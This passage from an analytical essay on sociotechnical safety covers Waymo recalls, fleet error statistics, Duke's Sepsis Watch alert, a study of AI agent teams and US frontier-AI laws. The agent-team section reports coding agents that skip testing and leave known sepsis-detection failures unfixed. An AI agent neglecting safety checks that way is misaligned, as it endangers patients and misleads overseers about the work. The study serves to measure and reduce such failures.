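The freeway problem also came back after a correction. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving each time. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covered 3,871 vehicles, attributes the errors to software that either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

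Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but three days later three more cars entered lanes marked closed by cones. The next day, a Waymo drove briefly on to the shoulder to try to pass police cars that were slowing traffic, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's DMV then took the cars off the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets on 18 November.

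The next day Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not always stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic at a junction told them to. Rivers reported at the end of November that Waymo was still working on a remedy for this second problem.

In these cases, restricting where the cars drive has been more dependable than correcting the software. A restriction takes effect at once, and anyone can see whether a Waymo is on a freeway. A software fix may address one cause and leave others. Waymo had finished the school-bus update 23 days before it filed the recall, so NHTSA could judge the update only afterwards, and it opened its recall query almost a year later. California could act faster because it controls whether the cars may drive there.

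Waymo used a temporary measure for flooded roads too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed for deep water on faster roads but did not stop, and an interim remedy applied to the whole fleet. A sensible rule would be to restrict the cars first and lift the restriction only after someone outside the company has checked the evidence. For roadworks, that evidence should include whether road authorities send Waymo their planned closures, since the closures in the first six incidents were planned.

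### One driver's error and a fleet's

If software wrongly passed a stopped school bus once in 10,000 encounters, a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each met one such bus every school day would make the mistake about 54 times in a 180-day school year. A commuter with the same error rate who met 100 such buses a year would make it about once a century, and nobody would notice a problem. The danger per encounter is the same, but the fleet's errors have a common cause, so one incident is evidence about every car. NHTSA reasoned this way after the Atlanta incident.

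Seven cars with the same software can also easily make the same mistake in the same area on one day, which seven human drivers would rarely do unless the cones were badly placed. This makes the crash statistics less reliable as a forecast, because Waymo combines all its software releases in one total and the Poisson calculation assumes that crashes are independent. A single update can change the whole fleet's risk overnight, as the September 2025 update did around school buses, even after years of good results under older software.

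The advantage of software updates is that a company can correct all its cars together, as Waymo did in 12 days. When a human driver gets a ticket, only that driver learns from it. But updates can also spread mistakes, and one of them introduced the school-bus fault.

There is also a moral difference. A driver who passes a bus through inattention usually had no particular reason to expect the lapse. Once Waymo's engineers had found the fault in October, the company could foresee that its cars would pass more buses, even if nobody knew which ones. It had time to think about whether to keep the cars near schools during those weeks. Its decision to do so may have been defensible, but it needs a better justification than a lapse does.

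Penalties for individual drivers fit this situation badly. Bot Mutiny mentions tickets of $300 in Austin, so Waymo would have paid $7,200 if all 24 incidents had led to one. The fleet meets far more buses than any one person, so comparing it with thousands of drivers, among whom 24 such violations might be unremarkable, is a fairer way to estimate danger. Comparing it with a single driver, who might lose their licence for 24 violations, is more apt for deciding what to do, because one company controls all the driving and can change it.

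### Do fewer injuries make the service acceptable?

When the school-bus recall became public, Waymo's statement began with its record of "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians", as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reported. Waymo also acknowledged that its cars had to do better. But a common defence of robotaxis goes further and treats such a record as an answer to complaints about particular violations. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

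1. The cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.
2. The service doesn't add so much driving that this gain disappears.
3. Insisting on better behaviour around, say, school buses would sacrifice the gain.
4. A service that reduces total injuries is acceptable, even if it breaks rules that protect particular people.

The first premise is well supported for city streets but unproven for freeways. The second is probably true. Waymo understates its case when it argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80 per cent to cancel the benefit. If a robotaxi has 18 per cent of the injury crashes of a human driver per mile, it could drive about five and a half miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

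The reply that delay leads to more deaths applies to the third premise. Waymo estimated that, at four million miles a week, it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. It also cites a model from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. These are good arguments against shutting the service down. But the Austin school district asked only that the cars stay off the road while students were using its buses, and Waymo refused.

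A rough calculation shows how that pause might have affected serious injuries. Suppose Waymo drives 400,000 miles a week in Austin, and the pause would remove a fifth of this during 36 school weeks, or 2.9 million miles. Human drivers in the areas of Austin where Waymo operates have 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so if they drove all of those miles, they would have about half a serious-injury crash a year. If the pause prevented 50 illegal passes, it would reduce serious injuries only if more than one pass in 100 led to one. None of the passes that Waymo or the NTSB has described caused a collision, so the actual risk may well be lower. Waymo could therefore have been right to refuse the pause, if only injuries are counted.

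The case for the district therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. A child who steps out in front of a bus relies on traffic staying stopped. The child can't tell whether an approaching car has detected anyone, and shouldn't have to. The law protects the child by requiring drivers to wait even when they see nobody. Waymo pointed out in its recall report that the car's sensors were still fully working as it passed the buses. Working sensors make an injury less likely, but the child then depends on them instead of on a stationary car.

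Defenders can reply that the people whom robotaxis save matter just as much, and that many of them are children. A parent might reasonably prefer streets with Waymo's cars to streets without them. This explains why the violations don't make the whole service unacceptable, but it justifies only what is needed to achieve the safety benefit. Passing school buses prevents no injuries, so the benefit can't excuse it, just as a surgeon's low death rate doesn't excuse operating with unwashed hands. Most people would also say that a company has a stronger duty not to endanger children through its own driving than to prevent crashes by other drivers.

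Waymo also had an option between a pause and doing nothing. It could have kept its cars still beside any stopped school bus until the stop arm folded back, whatever a remote assistant said, even if this wasted some minutes. That would have kept nearly all the safety benefit. When such an option exists, the third premise fails, and there is no need to decide how many prevented crashes would justify breaking a promise to a child.

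Caution around children also takes more than obeying the law, because a car can be within the speed limit near a school at drop-off time and still be going too fast. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that it was drop-off time and that a crossing guard and other children were nearby.

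### Breaking a rule to stay safe

A car that never broke a traffic rule would sometimes be dangerous, but the school-bus and freeway failures show the risk of breaking rules too readily. In both cases, the software gave too much weight to a reasonable aim. Cars passed a school bus's stop arm to avoid blocking the bus, and drove between cones on a freeway to avoid a hazard.

Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that an officer's instructions override the posted rules. A car breaks the law if it moves off on green while an officer is signalling it to stop, but it can legally pass a red light when an officer waves it through. The software therefore has to recognise who is directing traffic at the junction.

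A real exception to a rule could reasonably require that obeying the rule would put someone in serious danger, and that no lawful action, such as slowing down or waiting, would remove the danger. The car could also reasonably have to establish that the people the rule protects are safe, and to break the rule as briefly as possible.

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light just beyond a railway crossing, with its rear still over the tracks. The warning bells start, and a train will arrive in 25 seconds. The light will stay red for 40 seconds. The car can't reverse because there is traffic behind it. It needs to move 20 metres forward to clear both the tracks and the junction, which takes about 4.5 seconds if it accelerates at 2 m/s².

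The red light protects people on the cross street, so the car has to check for them first. If the nearest vehicle is 100 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h, it will arrive in 7.2 seconds, so the car can go at once and be clear with 2.7 seconds to spare. If that vehicle is 40 metres away, it will arrive in 2.9 seconds, and the car should let it pass before moving. The car must also wait for any pedestrians in its path. Even after a ten-second wait, it would be off the tracks about ten seconds before the train came.

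The same conditions lead to the opposite conclusion at a stopped school bus. Waiting ordinarily endangers nobody, and the bus may hide a child, so the car can't establish that the people the rule protects are safe. The software should disregard the stop arm only in a case like a fire or an officer's direct order.

The car at the railway crossing should also report the incident to its operator, and the operator should make such reports available to the regulator. The car was right to run the light, but a careful driver would have waited before the tracks until there was room on the far side. If many cars in the fleet report the same exception at the same place, either the software is sending cars onto the crossing too early or the signal timing is trapping people there, and the road authority needs to know.

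## The same principles in hospitals, AI agents and general-purpose models

Sociotechnical principles are fairly easy to apply to autonomous vehicles. The vehicles do one job, their crashes are usually obvious, and regulators can count the miles they drive. Hospital alerts, teams of AI agents and general-purpose language models each lack at least one of these advantages.

### An alert that ends in a phone call

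Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, and it is the leading cause of death among patients in American hospitals. Fast treatment matters, but even experts often disagree about who has it. In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using Sepsis Watch, which estimates the risk of sepsis for adults in its emergency department. Its developers, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, call it a sociotechnical system because much of the design concerned the people who would act on the estimate. It works in four steps:

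1. Every hour, a neural network calculates each patient's risk from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. Other software checks every five minutes whether the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis.
2. A tablet shows patients with a risk score above 60 per cent in red and those who already meet the criteria in black.
3. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team phones the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients.
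4. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks whether staff complete the recommended steps over the next six hours.

Only about one in five patients who scored above the 60 per cent threshold developed sepsis, so the score is not a literal probability. The developers accepted many false alarms but tried to limit how many people had to deal with them. An earlier alert had popped up over 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. For the new system, the developers chose a threshold that would give one nurse at most four high-risk alerts an hour. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that about seven patients a day were at high risk and another 14 met the criteria for sepsis.

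Uber had dealt with false alarms by delaying the car's braking. At Duke, a nurse sorted the alarms and a doctor examined the patient.

The developers also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, inspired by medicine labels. It warns staff not to use the model as a diagnosis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and tells them to stop using it if its performance declines. These limits resemble a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), although a hospital relies more on its staff to follow them.

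Nobody at Duke can fully explain why the network gives a particular patient a high score. The developers reply that doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. They relied on other safeguards, including a preregistered clinical trial, an outside safety board and a committee that met monthly. Their reply is a good one when the alert only prompts a doctor to examine the patient, because the examination is an independent check. It would be weaker if the software started treatment by itself.

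### The nurses' unplanned work

The developers expected nurses to phone the doctor and report the risk. The nurses also began to open the patient's chart before calling, so that they could answer the doctor's questions. This unplanned step took skill, because these nurses normally assessed patients in person.

The calls also disrupted the usual relationship between nurses and doctors. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital was questioning a doctor about the doctor's own patient, based on a number that neither could explain. Madeleine Clare Elish, who introduced the term "moral crumple zone", studied the project with Elizabeth Anne Watkins. They called the nurses' efforts to make the new arrangement work "repair", according to Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*. The nurses thought carefully about how to present the scores, and Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they used what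 they knew about the team's schedules.

The committee also changed the plan so that nurses phoned the bedside nurse directly, instead of a senior nurse at intake who was supposed to pass the message on. This fits Cherns's principle that information should go first to the people who can act on it.

A hospital that bought only the software would therefore miss much of what made Sepsis Watch usable. Duke's staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not counting time from students and other trainees. A requirement that "a nurse reviews each alert" would also need to specify how much time the nurse has for each review. Otherwise the hospital could repeat Uber's mistake of assigning someone a safety task without checking whether they could do it.

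### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

The trial compared patients before and after the launch. Its main measure was how often staff completed a "bundle" of treatment steps, and deaths were a secondary measure. In the six months before September 2018, 51 per cent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a blood culture and a lactate test within three hours. About 9 per cent died in hospital. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the trial as completed in July 2019 with 32,003 participants. The developers reported better completion of the bundle in a fact sheet but gave no figures, and their 2020 study contained no clinical results.

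Completing the sepsis bundle is a doubtful measure of saving lives, because a hospital can improve its score without helping patients much. American hospitals had to start reporting their compliance to the government in October 2015. Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, studied 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals and found that lactate testing rose immediately after reporting began, but deaths and transfers to hospice care did not change. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* suggests one reason. Patients who did not get the full bundle tended to be older and harder to diagnose, and after adjustment for such differences, completing the bundle had no clear link with survival.

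Later studies of sepsis alerts also show clearer improvements in treatment than in survival. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found only nine suitable studies of AI tools for hospital and general doctors. Four concerned sepsis, and all four found faster or more complete treatment. In a Thai trial, 68 per cent of patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff saw an AI alert, compared with 60 per cent when staff saw a conventional one. Two of the four studies reported fewer deaths, but neither was randomised.

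One of these two covered a sepsis prediction system called COMPOSER, which alerts nurses in two emergency departments. The death rate among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical model predicted it would have been without the system. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that patients received antibiotics sooner where nurses said they had notified a doctor, which happened in about 55 per cent of cases. This makes it more plausible that the alert helped and suggests that much of the benefit depended on what the nurse did next.

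The largest randomised trial used a simple rule instead of AI. According to Critical Care Reviews, five Saudi hospitals introduced the alert ward by ward, covering 60,055 admissions. The death rate was 3.2 per cent with the alert and 3.1 per cent without it. After researchers adjusted for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15 per cent lower with the alert. The adjustment was necessary because the mix of patients kept changing during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it makes the result less certain. More patients on the alert wards also started dialysis or caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

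Accuracy also varies between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested software from the company Epic, which 731 hospitals were using in August 2025. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

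Even with the right threshold, most alerts were false, because sepsis is uncommon. Of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 had sepsis, and the software caught 25 of them. It also wrongly flagged 163 of the other 959 (17 per cent), so only 25 of its 188 alerts (13 per cent) were correct. Each hospital therefore needs to test the software on its own patients and decide who will handle the false alarms. Britain's draft Principle 10 similarly requires data from the places where a vehicle will drive.

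### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, for example to run code or send messages. Developers can combine several agents into a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent that uses the same model.

One of their tasks also involved sepsis. The agents had to write a program to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the 28 patients with sepsis and keep the average cost to $1,000.

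Nobody could meet both goals. Catching 27 patients costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

A budget of $1,000 covers treatment for only 14 patients, half of those with sepsis. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and the researchers measured how the agents balanced the two.

A single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. On Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points on two other models and 5 points or less on the remaining two.

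In another task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, many of which were popular misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't assume that a team of agents will be safe because the single agent is, or because the team did well on another task.

The researchers' main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency. Agents in a team mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than an agent working alone to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed sepsis cases, or to fix the problem once they noticed. Averaged over all five models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs in which agents had done the same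 amount of testing, noticing problems and trying to fix them. This is good evidence for the explanation, though the agents' behaviour was classified by another AI model that had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its classifications. The explanation fits the news task less well.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap in several ways.

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
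|---|---|
| Agents review one another's work, even with instructions to check safety | No reliable improvement |
| All agents share a group chat | Partial improvement on two models |
| Every coder is told to take responsibility for the safety of the whole program | No reliable improvement |
| The project manager writes a safety specification | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One coder is the safety lead and may change any part of the program | Effective on three models, uneven on two |
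| Safety lead and specification together | As safe as a single agent on all five models |

The combination was also the most reliable in the news task, though it left an 8-point gap on one model. Its two parts seem to work differently. A safety lead made testing and fixing more likely, while the specification appears to have made each coder more cautious.

The most useful result for other systems is that shared responsibility failed. Under Rule 2 of the rules on computing artifacts, one person's responsibility doesn't shrink because others are involved. That may be true morally, but these agents behaved as if their responsibility did shrink. Uber's test division might also have been safer with one qualified person clearly in charge of safety.

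These results warrant caution, partly because all five models came from one company. The safety score counted only how many sepsis cases the program caught, so a program that treated all 100 patients would have had a perfect safety score at a cost of $4,000 per patient. The target was the single agent's behaviour, but a hospital might prefer a different balance. An AI safety lead can check a program but can't answer to a patient's family, so the company or hospital using the team still has to name a person who will.

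### Settling the choice before writing the code

The agents had two conflicting goals and no rule for choosing between them. In a real hospital, people should make that choice before anyone writes the program, and several methods can help them.

Woodgate and Ajmeri classify the ethical principles that such people could apply. They distinguish broad themes such as fairness and transparency, which they call "AI keystones", from rules in moral philosophy that can guide a specific choice. Their taxonomy, drawn from 60 papers, is a tree with 25 nodes. One main branch covers duties and rights, and the other covers theories that start from a good to be achieved.

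Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients with a fever and 20 without, and must choose between two settings for its sepsis alert.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught among 100 patients with a fever | 90 | 80 |
| Caught among 20 patients without a fever | 10 | 16 |
| Total caught | 100 | 96 |

Utilitarianism favours A because its total benefit is greater. The maximin rule favours B because it raises the worst-off group's chance of detection from 50 to 80 per cent. Egalitarianism also favours B, because both groups then have the same chance. But if the hospital already uses A, a rule against doing harm might count against switching, since ten patients with a fever would be worse off.

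The taxonomy makes the disagreement clear but doesn't determine which principle should take priority. People also still have to define the benefit they are adding up. If the hospital counted deaths prevented instead of cases caught, the totals might favor the other option.

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue that "safe" is often vague, and that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness. Sometimes there is a right answer that nobody knows yet, such as how many deaths an hour's delay causes, and more research may help. Sometimes different groups use a word differently. Experts have several definitions of sepsis, for example, and a hospital has to agree on one for its own purposes. In the hardest cases, there is no common scale for comparing outcomes such as one patient's missed infection and another's needless antibiotics.

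Developers often settle all three kinds of question privately when they choose a definition or a threshold. Dobbe and colleagues want them to do it openly, with ways for the people affected to object before and after the system goes into use. They regard this deliberation as a goal of AI safety, not just a means to it. In practice, though, deliberation may never end, and articulate groups may dominate it. A hospital could deal with the first problem by setting a deadline and a temporary threshold, then reviewing the choice after a few months of results. The second problem is harder, as the workshops on Dora showed, because even a careful ethics case began without patients' representatives.

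In 2021 the engineering body IEEE published a more detailed procedure, standard 7000. A team describes the system, its setting and the people it may affect. The team asks those people what they value, prompting them to consider benefits and harms, effects on character, and duties. It then ranks the values, turns them into requirements and records which value each requirement comes from.

For a sepsis alert, one value might be protection from unnecessary treatment. Requirements can apply to staff as well as software, so the requirement here could be that a doctor examines every patient before prescribing antibiotics. The measure could be the share of treated patients who turn out to have no infection. A company can follow every step of the standard and still rank the values badly, so outsiders need to see the ranking as well as a certificate.

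Herrmann compared such newer approaches with older principles for designing work. He sorted the recommendations in 18 papers on human-centred AI into eight groups and used them to revise eight sociotechnical rules of thumb. The AI guidelines place more emphasis on fairness to people who never use the system. The older rules cover questions that AI guidelines can easily omit, such as whether the people who do extra work also benefit from it. That question would have been useful at Duke, where nurses did much of the unplanned work.

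Herrmann also points out that trust spreads through informal contact. People may trust an AI system because a colleague they respect trusts it, and Duke's developers relied on this when they asked respected doctors and nurses to promote Sepsis Watch. But people could come to trust a bad system just as easily in this way. The original rules of thumb came from 13 cases, only one of which involved problems with AI, so the revised ones still need testing in practice.

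### State laws on frontier AI

These methods assume that developers know what their system is for. A general-purpose model can write letters, analyse contracts, run software and give medical advice, often for people its developer doesn't know. Three American states have passed laws for companies that develop the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) summarises the first two laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the third. The main tools in these laws resemble those of vehicle regulation.

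| Tool | Automated vehicles | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Britain and the EU require approval before a vehicle drives itself on public roads | No approval before release; New York has opened a register of large developers |
| Account of safety | A safety case for one system in a stated setting | A published framework for managing severe risks |
| Incident reports | Serious crashes within five days, under NHTSA's order | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California |
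| Outside checks | Authorities audit the manufacturer and can demand more tests | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Penalties | Fines, or loss of permission to operate | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |

New York's deadline is stricter than NHTSA's, but the state laws focus on much rarer events. California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time with poor medical advice would not meet this definition, whereas the EU's suggested limit for driverless vehicles counts every death.

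A published framework also differs from a safety case because it mainly describes how the company that wrote it will assess and reduce risk. Illinois's audits may help, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily if auditors check only whether it followed that framework. The audits would be more useful if auditors judged whether the evidence supports the company's claims about each model.

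A defence of the lighter approach is that nobody yet knows the right tests for these models, and detailed rules could soon be out of date. The UN let manufacturers choose their methods for a similar reason, but an authority must still accept the manufacturer's argument before it approves the vehicle. None of the three states gives a regulator that power over a new model. New York's duties apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a fine of $1 million is small for a company of that size.

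### What does not carry over from vehicles

Even a state that wanted to approve general-purpose models the way vehicles are approved would find it difficult, because these models have no bounded operating domain, no licensed human to compare them with, and no agreed unit of exposure.

Waymo can keep its cars off freeways until it fixes a fault there. The developer of a general-purpose model can block some requests, but it can't list every situation in which people will use the model. The usual solution proposed is to approve each use separately. A regulator might allow a model to draft discharge letters in hospitals but not to prescribe drugs. Duke's fact sheet set such limits for a specialised model, and someone could write a similar sheet for each approved use of a general-purpose one.

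Approving a general model separately for each use would also make it easier to compare with humans, because people are licensed for particular jobs, such as doctor, lawyer or accountant, and not for everything a general model does. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases, with some of the doctors using GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and the others 74, which was not a significant difference. The trial shows that researchers can test a general model in one job against professionals who work without it.

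The trial dates from 2024, however, and is weak evidence about today's far stronger models. If approval depended on such tests, a developer would have to repeat some of them after major updates. That would be reasonable, since Waymo's school-bus fault began with an update, but it could delay improvements that help patients. An acceptable compromise might be to repeat a short set of tests before each update and run fuller trials less often.

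Some abilities have no useful human benchmark. If thousands of agents can search the world's software for security flaws at once, it hardly matters whether each one is as careful as a competent programmer. Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent rather than with a person. This comparison can show whether teamwork makes behaviour worse, but not whether the single agent was safe enough.

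The choice of unit can also change how safe a system looks. Suppose two chatbots each serve a million people a month and each give 100 dangerous medical answers. People have two conversations a month with the first and ten with the second. The first gives 50 dangerous answers per million conversations and the second gives 10, so the second looks five times safer, even though the risk per person is the same. A company could therefore report whichever unit makes its chatbot look safer.

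For a single use, people can often agree on a better unit. For a sepsis alert, it might be missed cases per 1,000 patients, reported together with false alarms per nurse. Regulators could require every company in that field to report the same figures. This would work less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers look for a model's weaknesses and share what they find. If someone has just discovered how to bypass the safeguards, a million harmless conversations are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

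Approval by use also can't prevent harm from uses that nobody would submit for approval, such as planning a cyberattack. For these, regulators need to have the model itself tested before release and to require its developer to fix faults that appear in many uses. The company or hospital that deploys the model could be responsible for the setting, the staff and the local results. This division resembles the European Commission's proposal to make vehicle manufacturers responsible for design and operators for operation.

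Developers can monitor and correct a model after release only while they still control it. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run a copy, and the company can neither monitor nor recall those copies. A regulator can accept some uncertainty when approving a car because the manufacturer can correct faults months after selling it. A company can't do the same for downloaded copies of a model, so the tests before release need to be correspondingly stricter.
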